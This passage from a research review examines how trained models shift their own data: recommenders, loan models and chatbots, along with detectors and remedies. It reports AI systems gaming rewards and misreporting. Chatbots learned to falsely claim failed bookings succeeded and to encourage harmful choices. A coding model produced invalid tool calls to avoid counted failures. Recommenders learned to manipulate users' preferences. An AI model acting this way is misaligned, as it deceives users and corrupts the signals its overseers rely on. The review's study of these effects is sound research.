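Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy at each step. If a learner improves its environment, the next learner to arrive there benefits. If N is larger than T, the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

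In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that half of the agents cooperate. With swapping, each agent plays against another agent's previous action, which has about an even chance of being cooperation whatever the first agent does. Defectors then average 0 and cooperators −1/2, so selection favours the defectors. Swapping removes the cooperators' advantage over defectors without changing the reward table or the selection method.

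In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop. The main exception was the smallest population with the shortest interval (10 agents and T = 1), where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped the Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation, because it broke the link between an agent's present action and the state it was in. The behaviour mostly disappeared once learners could no longer benefit from the changes they made, which suggests that this benefit caused it.

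### The simulated news site

The third experiment used a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived, the recommender put one article at the top of the page, and the user clicked on an article. The recommender was a small neural network with one hidden layer, trained by supervised learning to predict which article the user would click.

The user type's loyalty then rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article. Loyal types visit more often, so this changes P(x). The user type also becomes more interested in the kind of article at the top, which changes P(y|x). Krueger and colleagues based these rules on two effects psychologists have studied: people seek out what already suits them, and repeated exposure makes claims seem more credible. A recommender can score better when it has fewer types of user to predict, or when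 users' interests are narrower.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with a population of 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the site. In one condition, an outer loop replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every 10 steps. In the control condition, the recommenders trained without this outer loop. Both conditions used the same random seeds.

The simulation's rules made users drift in both conditions. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single user type. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. This extra shift is the evidence for an incentive, since the control condition shows how much shift the recommenders caused without selection.

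The extra shift could still be a side effect of accuracy. A more accurate recommender shows people more of what they like, so it might change its audience faster even if selection never favoured shift itself. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the amount of shift at equal levels of accuracy. Recommenders under selection caused less shift than the control group below 60% accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

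That comparison helps but is not decisive, because shift itself makes users easier to predict. Two recommenders may be equally accurate even though one learned more about its users and the other ended up with users who were easier to predict. A cleaner control would select recommenders by their accuracy on a fresh audience with the original mix of tastes. This would still favour good predictors without rewarding them for a changed audience. The results also depend on the settings. They held as long as the initial mix of users was close to uniform and loyalty changed faster than interests.

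On the news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in the selected recommenders, and it made learning harder for the others. Every copy of the environment in the unit tests presents the same problem, but the copies of the news site become different as their audiences change, so a recommender that suits one copy may do badly in the next. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) removed the incentive by another method on the same simulated site, but found that this doesn't guarantee safety in an unstable environment.

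### Recommenders trained on long-term engagement

Developers can reward a recommender for later results with an outer loop or by training it directly on engagement over many steps. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders trained the second way with myopic ones on simulated users.

Carroll and colleagues represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, with all users starting around 130°. Users choose randomly among the items on offer, but are more likely to choose those that match their taste. The predictability of their choices peaks at tastes of 80° and 270°, and a recommender can get more engagement from predictable users. Tastes also change, following a rule the researchers adapted from work in economics. Users move towards tastes that they expect the recommender to serve well, while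 still giving weight to what they like now.

They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole interaction, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. A third recommender chose at random, to show how tastes would move without a system trying to increase engagement. Carroll and colleagues then scored the recommendations in three ways, averaged over 1,000 simulated interactions:

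| Engagement according to | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced 31% more engagement than myopic training by concentrating users in one part of the circle. Their eventual choices were worth roughly nothing to them when judged by their original tastes. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but much less. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way.

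These comparisons separate the kinds of shift better than the news site did. The random recommender gives an estimate of the shift that would have happened anyway, and the myopic one shows how far users move when the training doesn't reward long-term influence. For the last column, Carroll and colleagues added the scores in the second and third rows to the reward, so that the recommender no longer gained by moving users away from those tastes. With the same algorithm and time horizon, it kept users much closer to their original tastes, so the reward must account for much of the original shift.

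Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-term recommender without letting it interact with these users. They fitted a model of user behavior to 7,500 records of past interactions, then trained the recommender on users simulated by that model. When they tested it on the original simulated users, it scored 6.40 for engagement and −1.24 by the users' original tastes. Fitting a recommender directly to old clicks hides the incentive to change people, but training it on a model of how people change, built from those clicks, can reveal the incentive again.

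Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-term learner would act on its incentive, and they warn that real settings may lack this property and that real users are more complicated. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) made a similar choice in a simulation of political news, where users become more polarised when they see posts from the other side. A Q-learning agent trained on a whole series of recommendations to each user learned to exploit this for reward. Both experiments show that standard algorithms can find such an opportunity when it exists, but simulations with hand-written users can't show whether it exists on real platforms.

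Simulating users with language models instead of hand-written rules makes their reactions less predictable, but doesn't by itself provide evidence of an incentive. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users browsed a film site that recommended only action and horror, then rated 500 randomly selected films. After more than 20 pages of browsing, they tended to rate the genres they had been shown higher and very different genres lower. If these ratings are a fair measure of taste, the simulated users' preferences shifted. But the recommender followed a fixed rule rather than one selected by training, so it wasn't rewarded for the shift.

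### Language models trained on simulated ratings

Chatbots may face similar incentives if their developers train them on ratings from users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. In each round, the researchers collected rated conversations with the current chatbot, then trained it towards the well-rated replies and away from the badly rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, and similar training had similar effects on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

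The settings differ in whether the chatbot changes anything about the user. In the therapy setting, users say that they want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some of them give good ratings to replies that encourage it. The conversation ends after one reply. The chatbot learned to encourage those users, even when they made up only 2% of the population, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This difference clearly shows that the ratings drove the behaviour. But each user's rule for rating replies was fixed from the start, and every conversation began from an opening generated in advance, so nothing carried over from one conversation to the next. The chatbot became better at getting good ratings from the users as they were, which is serious manipulation but not an example of gaining by shifting the data. The same is true of the setting with political questions,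 where the chatbot learned to agree with extreme opinions that users already held.

The advice setting is the closest to an incentivised shift. Users who are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, ask the chatbot. Those who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate later replies higher. The chatbot's first reply can therefore change the ratings it collects later by changing what the user does. Training counted those later ratings, so it rewarded the chatbot for getting users to go ahead. After training, the chatbot left out the drawbacks and made users much more likely to go ahead.

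The evidence for this setting is weaker than for the therapy setting because the main comparison is between the chatbot before and after training. A stronger control would be to repeat the training with users whose later ratings did not depend on their decisions. Williams and colleagues describe this setting as unrealistic because the simulated users enjoy the harmful choice and suffer no consequences before they give their ratings.

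In another setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. Users can't see what the tool did, and they give bad ratings when they hear about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but more often talked users out of booking. Unlike the lie, which doesn't immediately change users' plans, talking them out of a trip changes what they ask for next.

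Krueger and colleagues' account suggests longer time horizons should make such steering more common. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, which is plausible, but the prediction then remains untested for language models.

### Training on real users

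Experiments on real users don't rely on invented reactions, but *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) lists short observation periods and platform restrictions among their limits. A shift in people's tastes may take longer to appear than a typical A/B test lasts.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions, a heart that users can add to a message. They first trained a model on a million past messages to predict which would get a heart. They then trained each version of the chatbot on a combination of helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a heart, with a different weight on the last for each version. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to one of the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

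| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline, about 0.1% of messages) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye again and again for no reason. People had often given hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and past messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with zero weight is a good control for the effect of the reward on the chatbot, since everything else about the training was the same. (The smaller increase in hearts is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%, and may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even if the same person wrote several.)

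The test doesn't show that users changed. They may have reacted to each kind of message as they always had, and received more of the kinds that get hearts. The reward came from a fixed model of past reactions that scored each reply separately, so making users more likely to give hearts later would not have raised it. The repeated goodbyes are therefore a case of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. They aren't evidence of an incentive to shift users' preferences. Han and colleagues could have tested for such a shift by later showing the same messages to users from all three groups and comparing how often they gave hearts.

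The same ambiguity affects recommenders in commercial use. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that trains by reinforcement learning on its own users' reactions. In live tests, this raised watch time by 0.61% and time spent in the app by 0.30%, compared with 0.54% and 0.27% for training on a separate reward model. The report's case for live reactions is that they directly reflect what users want and so are harder to game. But if the recommender can change what users want, their reactions will reflect that change too. The gains might come from better predictions, changed habits or both, and total watch time can't show which.

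*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives better evidence that a system in live use changed its own training data. In it, the software company Cursor describes how it trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Composer works partly by calling tools, for instance to read a file. The developers originally discarded any example in which the tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never counted against it.

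A model could learn from examples that its developers threw away. One likely mechanism is that training made other responses to hard tasks less probable, because they failed and counted against the model. The probabilities of all possible responses have to add up to 1, so the broken calls became more probable. Hard tasks would then drop out of the training data, much as the wide readers drop out of the news site's audience, except that the programmers and their tasks are still there and only the records have changed.

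Jackson and colleagues say they fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. This supports the view that the old rule had been rewarding broken calls, although they give no figures for this case and describe no control group. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers changed the reward. This fall again changed which examples the model trained on, but the account contains no evidence that the programmers began to behave differently.

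## How to tell the kinds apart in practice

Suppose a lender finds that the default rate among applicants with a credit score of 60 has doubled in a year. There may have been a recession. The lender's own model may have rated these applicants as risky, so they were charged a higher interest rate and could no longer afford the loan. Or applicants may have learned that 60 is the cut-off and raised their scores to reach it. A cluster of applicants at exactly 60 would suggest gaming, but the same cluster would appear if a rival lender had started referring everyone it turned down at that score. Any change in P(x, y) could have occurred without the model's influence, so the lender can't determine the cause from records of x and y alone.

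A model can also change the records without changing the people in them. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) mentions an old version of this problem in medicine, where a diagnostic test's result affects whether the patient gets a definitive check, such as a biopsy. If a hospital starts sending patients with milder results for biopsies, the share of biopsies that find cancer will probably fall, even if cancer is as common as before.

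Automatic drift detectors don't reliably tell the kinds apart. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested two popular detectors on simulated data in which a classifier's predictions changed who appeared next. ADWIN, which checks for changes in the features, detected the drift at all but the weakest setting, but it also reacts to ordinary drift. DDM, which checks for a rising error rate, never detected it, because the feedback didn't raise the classifier's error and sometimes lowered it. A detector like DDM would also miss a recommender driving away its least predictable readers.

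### When a prediction can't be separated from its effect

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask what a lender could learn if it also kept a record of its predictions. In their model, a person's features x determine the prediction ŷ, and the outcome y depends on both:

y = g(x, ŷ) + noise

The lender wants to know E[y | x, do(ŷ)], the average outcome for people with features x if it gave them the prediction ŷ, regardless of what its current model predicts. It could then work out the effect of a new model before deploying it.

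The kinds are hard to tell apart because the current model computes its prediction ŷ from x. In an invented example, x is the number of payments a person has missed, the model predicts a default risk of 10% per missed payment, and the records show exactly that rate. At least three explanations fit these records, but they imply different default rates for people with three missed payments if the lender switched to a model that predicts 6% per missed payment.

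| Explanation | Default rate (%) | Under the old model | Under the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions have no effect | 10x | 30% | 30% |
| Predictions have some effect | 5x + 0.5ŷ | 30% | 24% |
| Predictions are wholly self-fulfilling | ŷ | 30% | 18% |

More records from the old model would not help, since it gave everyone with three missed payments the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the effect of a prediction can't be identified if the prediction is a fixed function of the features. They give three conditions under which it can be identified.

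The most straightforward method is to add a random amount to each prediction. People with the same features then get different predictions, and the lender can compare their outcomes. This reveals only the effect of predictions that the randomised model had some chance of making. It would also mean charging people random interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently rules out.

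The lender can also identify the effect if the model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. Suppose the model predicts 10x + x², and the lender knows that the direct effect of missed payments on default is linear. If the second explanation is true, the records show 10x + 0.5x². The curve can only have come from the predictions, so each predicted point must add half a point to defaults. But if the direct relation is itself curved, this estimate is wrong, and the lender could not detect the mistake from these records.

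Finally, the model may give only a few distinct predictions, such as "low risk" and "high risk". Applicants just on either side of the dividing line are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in defaults there is probably an effect of the label. Economists call this method "regression discontinuity". It works best close to the line. To estimate the label's effect on people far from the line, the lender has to assume that features and predictions affect the outcome separately.

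Gaming would undermine that comparison, because people just above the line may be there only because they raised their own scores. The theory rules this out by assuming that predictions change outcomes but not features. It also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on US census data, to which they added an effect of predictions on income. They trained a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the first model's prediction, then tested it on data generated with a different first model. When the original predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, including them made the second model worse than leaving them out, because it attributed the whole effect to the predictions. When the original predictions were rounded, more complex or even slightly noisy, including them brought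 the error down to that of a model trained directly on the new data. This method requires the developer to have saved the predictions, and few public datasets include them.

### A checkerboard of predictions

Gower-Winter and colleagues get the missing variation by assigning predictions according to a fixed pattern. Their checkerboard detector works as follows:

1. Divide the range of one feature into bands, and give neighbouring bands opposite labels. Everyone who arrives gets the label of their band, whether or not it is right.
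2. After a trial period of a set number of arrivals, swap the labels.
3. For each trial period and each class, compare the first arrivals with the last, and calculate how far the shares of correct and incorrect predictions have changed.
4. At the end, test whether the changes for correct predictions differ from the changes for incorrect ones.

The swap separates the model's effect from ordinary drift. Suppose people who get a loan tell friends with similar finances, who then apply. Applications from a band will grow while its label is "approve" and stop growing after the swap. If applications are growing because a local factory has closed instead, they will keep growing under either label.

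In the main experiments, people came from 200 clusters spread along a single feature, 100 for each class. Whenever a cluster got the prediction it responded to, its weight rose by a fixed amount σ, so more people came from it. Each setting had 50 runs of 100,000 arrivals, usually with trial periods of 1,000 and comparisons between the first and last 100. Finally, a Mann-Whitney U test at a significance level of 0.01 checked whether values in one group tended to be higher than in another.

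Longer trial periods made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up. Two more experiments show how detection depends on the strength of the effect. In one, a matching prediction made similar people less common instead of more. In the other, only one of the two classes reacted.

| Strength (σ) | Detected when feedback is self-defeating | Detected when one class reacts |
|---|---|---|
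| 0 (no effect) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The detector rarely misses a strong effect, but at 0.0001 it reports an effect no more often than when none exists. Across all the experiments, it reported a non-existent effect in 0 to 20% of runs. A test at the 0.01 level should do so in only about 1% of runs, though Gower-Winter and colleagues call the observed rate low. The excess may arise because both groups of changes come from the same trial periods, whereas the test assumes independent samples. A developer should therefore treat a single detection with some caution.

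The detector tolerates some ordinary drift. When Gower-Winter and colleagues suddenly moved all the clusters to random new positions, false alarms stayed rare, and detection dropped sharply only if such moves happened more than once per trial period. Slow movement made little difference. But they point out that a cluster that drifts from one band into the next during a trial can look like feedback or hide it. Longer trial periods increase this risk because they leave more time for ordinary drift.

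The detector can also miss a model that has already had its effect. In one experiment, detection fell from 100% to 58% when a quarter of the arrivals got their predictions from an ordinary threshold classifier instead of the checkerboard, and to 4% when half did. The classifier had quickly pushed the stream into a stable state, leaving no further change to detect. So if a model has been in use for years and its data no longer drift, that is weak evidence that it has no influence.

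Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real dataset with known performative drift, so they added feedback to three existing ones. The detector was nearly perfect on the loan and water quality data for all but the weakest feedback. On the credit card data, where only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, it detected no drift at any feedback strength.

The main drawback is that about half of the checkerboard's predictions are wrong, because each band has each label half the time. That error rate might be tolerable for some film recommendations, but not for diagnoses.

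The checkerboard tests for a change that builds up during a trial, so it would probably miss a prediction that immediately affects only the outcome of the person who gets it, as when a higher interest rate makes a borrower default. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for that case, which gives groups of people different predictions and compares their outcomes. They find that the effect can be undetectable with too few interventions. By the usual formula, detecting the difference between default rates of 10% and 12% takes about 3,800 people in each group (for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level), which a small lender may not have.

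### Where in the causal chain the change began

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) sorts drift by its causal origin. It uses structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise, and defines drift as a change in some part of the model.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | A variable with no causes inside the model | A car detector trained on sunny days meets rain |
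| Endogenous | How an intermediate variable depends on its causes | Doctors prescribe higher doses for the same symptoms |
| Target | How the outcome depends on its causes | Patients become resistant to a drug |
| Confounder | Something that affects both a feature and the outcome | Patients are more severely ill, which affects both their treatment and their recovery |
| Structural | Which variables affect which | A new tax starts to affect demand |

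"Exogenous" here means only that the change began at the edge of the diagram. A recommender that drives away some of its readers could cause exogenous drift in this sense, even though the shift isn't ordinary. The deployed model is not one of the five origins, but it could in principle cause drift that starts at any of them.

Barboza and colleagues simulated each kind of drift and measured how far the features moved, how far the relation between features and outcome moved, and how much accuracy a classifier lost. They conclude that each kind has its own signature, but their results only partly support this. Target drift stands out because the features didn't move. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all moved both the features and the estimated relation, and differed mainly in how much accuracy fell. They acknowledge that such signatures don't necessarily identify the mechanism, especially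 when some causes are unobserved.

### How far a firm can move its users

An investigator can also ask how much change a firm is able to cause, which is what performative power measures. In symbols, Hardt and colleagues define it as

P = max over models f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is what their data would be if the firm deployed f, and dist is a distance measure suited to the question. Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single change the firm could make is a lower bound on P.

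Hardt and colleagues apply this to an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing, which is 21% of the second slot's average of about 0.0233. If the adverts one person sees don't affect what another person clicks on, a firm that can swap the two slots can change what people click on by at least that much. This measures where clicks go on the day, not whether anyone's tastes have changed.

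A firm can gain at most 4LP by steering people, where P is the firm's performative power and L limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. Low power can therefore rule out a large incentive to steer, but high power doesn't show that the firm would gain by steering.

### The same drift with and without a reward

Two news sites could use identical recommenders, which show the same articles to the same kinds of reader. At one site, the developers fitted the recommender to old clicks, and it happens to bore people who read widely. At the other, an editor chose it from twenty candidates because it was the most accurate over a year in which many of its users who read widely left. From now on, people who read widely would leave both sites at the same rate.

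Every method described so far would give the same results at both sites, because they all measure how readers react to the recommender, and readers react to what it shows them, not to how it acquired its parameters. Whether training rewarded the shift depends on what the firm is trying to maximise. An investigator can measure performative power without knowing this, which Hardt and colleagues count as an advantage.

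The investigator needs to know what the training score counted and over what period, whether any person or program chose between versions by how they performed in live use, and whether training involved a model of how users change. The loss function alone isn't enough, because in the unit tests for incentives, selection between learners changed their behaviour while the loss stayed the same.

If the records are incomplete, developers can instead change the reward and check whether the behaviour changes. They have to retrain the model, because a new reward has no effect on a model that is already trained. The new reward should still favour good predictions, or the system may cause less shift only because its predictions have got worse. If the shift shrinks over several runs, the old reward was probably responsible for part of it. If it doesn't, either the incentive was hidden from the learner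 or the learner wasn't able to pursue it.

### A recommender whose audience narrows

Suppose a news site finds that the share of its audience who read widely has fallen from 50% to 20% in a year, while its recommender's accuracy has risen from 70% to 76% (all the figures are invented). An investigator could ask five questions to tell which kinds of shift are involved.

1. Would the audience have narrowed anyway? To find out, the site needs a random group of readers who saw the newest articles first all year. If wide readers fell from 50% to 40% of that group, 10 of the 30 points are ordinary shift, and the recommender caused the other 20 relative to that baseline. A site that only starts such a group now may learn little, because most of the readers who were going to leave have left.

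2. Who changed, and why? Following individual readers shows whether wide readers left or stayed and narrowed their interests. Writers may have changed too. Hardt and colleagues note that people who make content for a platform may adjust it to rank higher. If writers had dropped unusual topics for that reason, the shift would be at least partly strategic. Suppose instead that the range of articles stayed the same, and wide readers left after weeks of dull front pages. The recommender's part of the shift is then performative and auto-induced, but not strategic.

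3. Does the narrowing raise the score? The recommender is still right 80% of the time about readers with settled tastes and 60% of the time about wide readers, so the whole gain comes from the changed mix. The ordinary part of the shift would have raised accuracy to 72% by itself, and the part that the recommender caused added another 4 points. An incentive is therefore present.

4. Did training pass that gain on to the learner? If the recommender only refits every night to clicks already collected, and nobody compares versions, the incentive is probably hidden. But suppose the records show that every three months the site replaced its least accurate versions with copies of the most accurate. Selection then favoured versions that had lost their wide readers.

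5. Does the narrowing follow the reward? The site could train two sets of recommenders from the same starting point, each with its own random groups of readers. It would select one set by accuracy on the audience each version has at the time, and the other by accuracy on newly recruited readers with the original mix of tastes. Suppose that, relative to the baseline group, the share of wide readers falls by 20 points in the first set and by 5 in the second. The reward then accounts for about 15 points, and the other 5 are a side effect.

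If the share fell by 20 points in both sets, the site would have no evidence that the reward caused the narrowing. That result would apply only to this learner and this training method. Krueger and colleagues found that new training methods can reveal hidden incentives, so the site would have to ask the last two questions again whenever it changed its method.

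## What remedy each kind calls for

When a model's performance drops, its developers usually retrain it on recent data, which suits ordinary shift. If a winter brings more snow, or new tyres change how dangerous snow is, the latest records describe the conditions the next crash predictor will face, and releasing that predictor doesn't change the weather. When only the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting the old records can also work.

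If the model caused the shift, releasing its successor may cause another. Retraining may then never settle on one model, as Perdomo and colleagues showed, or it may settle on the worst one available. Retraining is also a poor defence against gaming, since the lender who retrained every year got stuck at a cut-off of 65 when the optimum was 70.

Retraining doesn't remove an incentive to cause shift either. If a news site refits its recommender to old clicks every night, the incentive to drive away readers with wide interests is hidden but still present, and it will show once an editor starts comparing versions by their live accuracy. Retraining may also speed up the narrowing of the audience. As these readers leave, they account for fewer of the recent clicks, so the next recommender has less data on those who remain and will probably serve them worse.

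### Aiming for the lowest performative risk

Miller and colleagues call repeated retraining inadequate for performative shift and argue that training should account for the model's effects in advance. They propose first estimating the distribution map and then choosing the model with the lowest performative risk under that estimate. Suppose the developer of the coin model tries θ = 0 and θ = 0.2, and sees heads in 70% and 74% of tosses when X = +1. The influence of the prediction, ε, is then 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. The developer can now calculate the performative risk of every model and pick the optimal one, θ = 0.333, without having deployed it before.

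Miller and colleagues prove that the method works efficiently for maps in which deployment moves every data point in proportion to the model's parameters. They also show that, under a further condition on the map, performative risk is a bowl-shaped function of the parameters if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining. A developer can then find the optimum by moving downhill in small steps.

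But performative risk includes the steering term, so a learner that minimises it benefits from changing people whenever that makes them easier to predict. In the loan example, 10% of borrowers default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to defaults. If p is the predicted risk, the expected squared error after deployment is 0.1 + 0.3p. For a riskier group, in which 30% default at the lowest rate, the error is 0.3 − 0.1p.

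| Defaults at the lowest rate | Stable prediction | Resulting defaults | Optimal prediction | Resulting defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 60% | 100% | 80% |

The optimal model treats the first group as certain to repay. That is false, but it lowers their defaults to 10%, compared with 20% under retraining. The model also falsely treats the second group as certain to default, which raises their defaults from 60% to 80%. Both changes serve the bank's objective of minimizing squared error, because defaults are easier to predict when the default rate is closer to 0% or 100%. The squared error doesn't account for which rate the borrowers would prefer.

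Researchers in the two literatures therefore have opposite goals for the same quantity. Miller and colleagues look for efficient ways to reach the performative optimum, while Krueger and colleagues want to stop learners from improving their scores by changing the data distribution. Hardt and colleagues point out that a platform optimising for results after deployment can steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict and more profitable, for example by rewarding video makers for consistency or recommending addictive videos.

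The optimum is nearly harmless if the firm has little performative power, because it has little to gain by steering people. With more power, the result depends on whether the loss falls when people's lives go better. It does for the first group of borrowers, and for a collision alarm whose developers score it by how few crashes happen. A developer can't learn this from the distribution map, because the map describes what people will do, not whether it is good for them.

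Dealing with strategic shift often means anticipating how people will react. The lender's optimal cut-off of 70 works because it takes applicants' reactions into account. If someone worried about steering made the lender compare cut-offs using the scores applicants would have had without reacting, the lender would go back to 60, and 10% of applicants would again get loans they couldn't repay. Yet the same change could stop a recommender from gaining from changes in its readers' tastes.

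### How far ahead the learner plans

One way to hide the incentive is to train the learner only on immediate results. Krueger and colleagues recommend this approach, called myopia, while others have suggested that a longer planning horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward, removes some harmful incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

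A short training horizon limits what a system can learn to do. If changing someone's mind takes five conversations, a system trained on a horizon of three can't complete the change during training, so it can't learn to do it.

The horizon also affects whether influence is worthwhile. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories reduces reward by 100 in the first round and increases it by 100 in every later one. The total effect is −100 after one round, 0 after two and +100 after three, so influence is worthwhile only if the horizon is at least three rounds. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where a person can be in one of two states of mind, the change between them is permanent and nothing happens by chance. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough.

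The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can hide the long-term harm of influence. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example. Suppose an ordinary article gets one click on average and a clickbait headline gets 1.5, but a reader who falls for clickbait stops trusting the site, so everything it shows them afterward gets only 0.5 (the numbers are invented). With a horizon of one article, clickbait is the best choice. With a horizon of ten, opening with clickbait gets 1.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 6 clicks, while ten ordinary articles get 10. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

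By Carroll and colleagues' definition, even the one-step system has an incentive for influence, since every optimal policy makes the reader more distrustful than doing nothing would. The distrust is a side effect of the headline that training rewards, and doesn't itself bring in clicks. Myopia therefore fails here for a different reason than in the Q-learning experiments, where a supposedly myopic agent benefited from its own earlier actions. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes all incentives for influence, and that a myopic system may also be much less useful.

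### Leaving one causal route out of the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes keeping the long horizon and changing what counts towards the score. Designers first pick out the "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as people's political opinions. The learner gets credit for its actions' effects on the reward, except effects that pass through the delicate parts.

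Let U be the score, a an action, and Z(a) the state of the delicate part after that action. Ordinary training maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)). The path-specific objective is instead

U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action. The learner's own action counts, but the designers calculate the score as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under the default.

In the earlier example of polarising posts, ordinary training favours political posts because polarised users click on them 60% of the time, while everyone clicks on apolitical posts 40% of the time. If the default is to show apolitical posts, the path-specific objective scores political posts by how often unpolarised users click on them. That rate is 30%, below the 40% for apolitical posts, so the best policy is to show apolitical posts.

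This method does not prevent side effects. If users who aren't polarised clicked on political posts 45% of the time, the system would show them those posts to get the direct clicks, and they would become polarised anyway. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. According to the paper, this is hard to prove.

In the test on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, the researchers treated users' interests as delicate. In each round of selection, they ranked recommenders by the score they would have had with, for example, users' original interests. Interests then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased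 it later.

The researchers did not treat loyalty as delicate, because they thought it fair for a site to win visitors by serving them well. As intended, the method did not noticeably change how fast the mix of visitors shifted. It would therefore not remove the incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict, unless the designers also treated the make-up of the audience as delicate.

The designers also have to estimate Z(ā), which nobody observes. The paper suggests simulating a trusted policy, using a simple rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or holding that part at its current value. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effect the objective requires, so they need a simulator or further causal assumptions.

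### Rewarding no change

A learner with no incentive to change people differs from one with an incentive to keep them as they are. *Path-Specific Objectives* illustrates the first with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them to get the higher reward. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

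Now suppose the designers reward the agent for keeping the person on the path. This still discourages the agent from pushing, but also gives it a reason to stop the person from stepping aside by choice. Similarly, a recommender that loses reward whenever its readers' tastes change has an incentive to keep them away from anything that might change their minds.

Carroll and colleagues show that scoring a system by people's original preferences can still lock people in, even though their later preferences don't affect the score. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he recovers by chance, to convert him back. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because while he is a believer he will repeat that he wants more. Scoring by original preferences can also push people into changes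 they dislike. Derek, in another of their examples, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition motivates him to write and keeps him writing while he is miserable.

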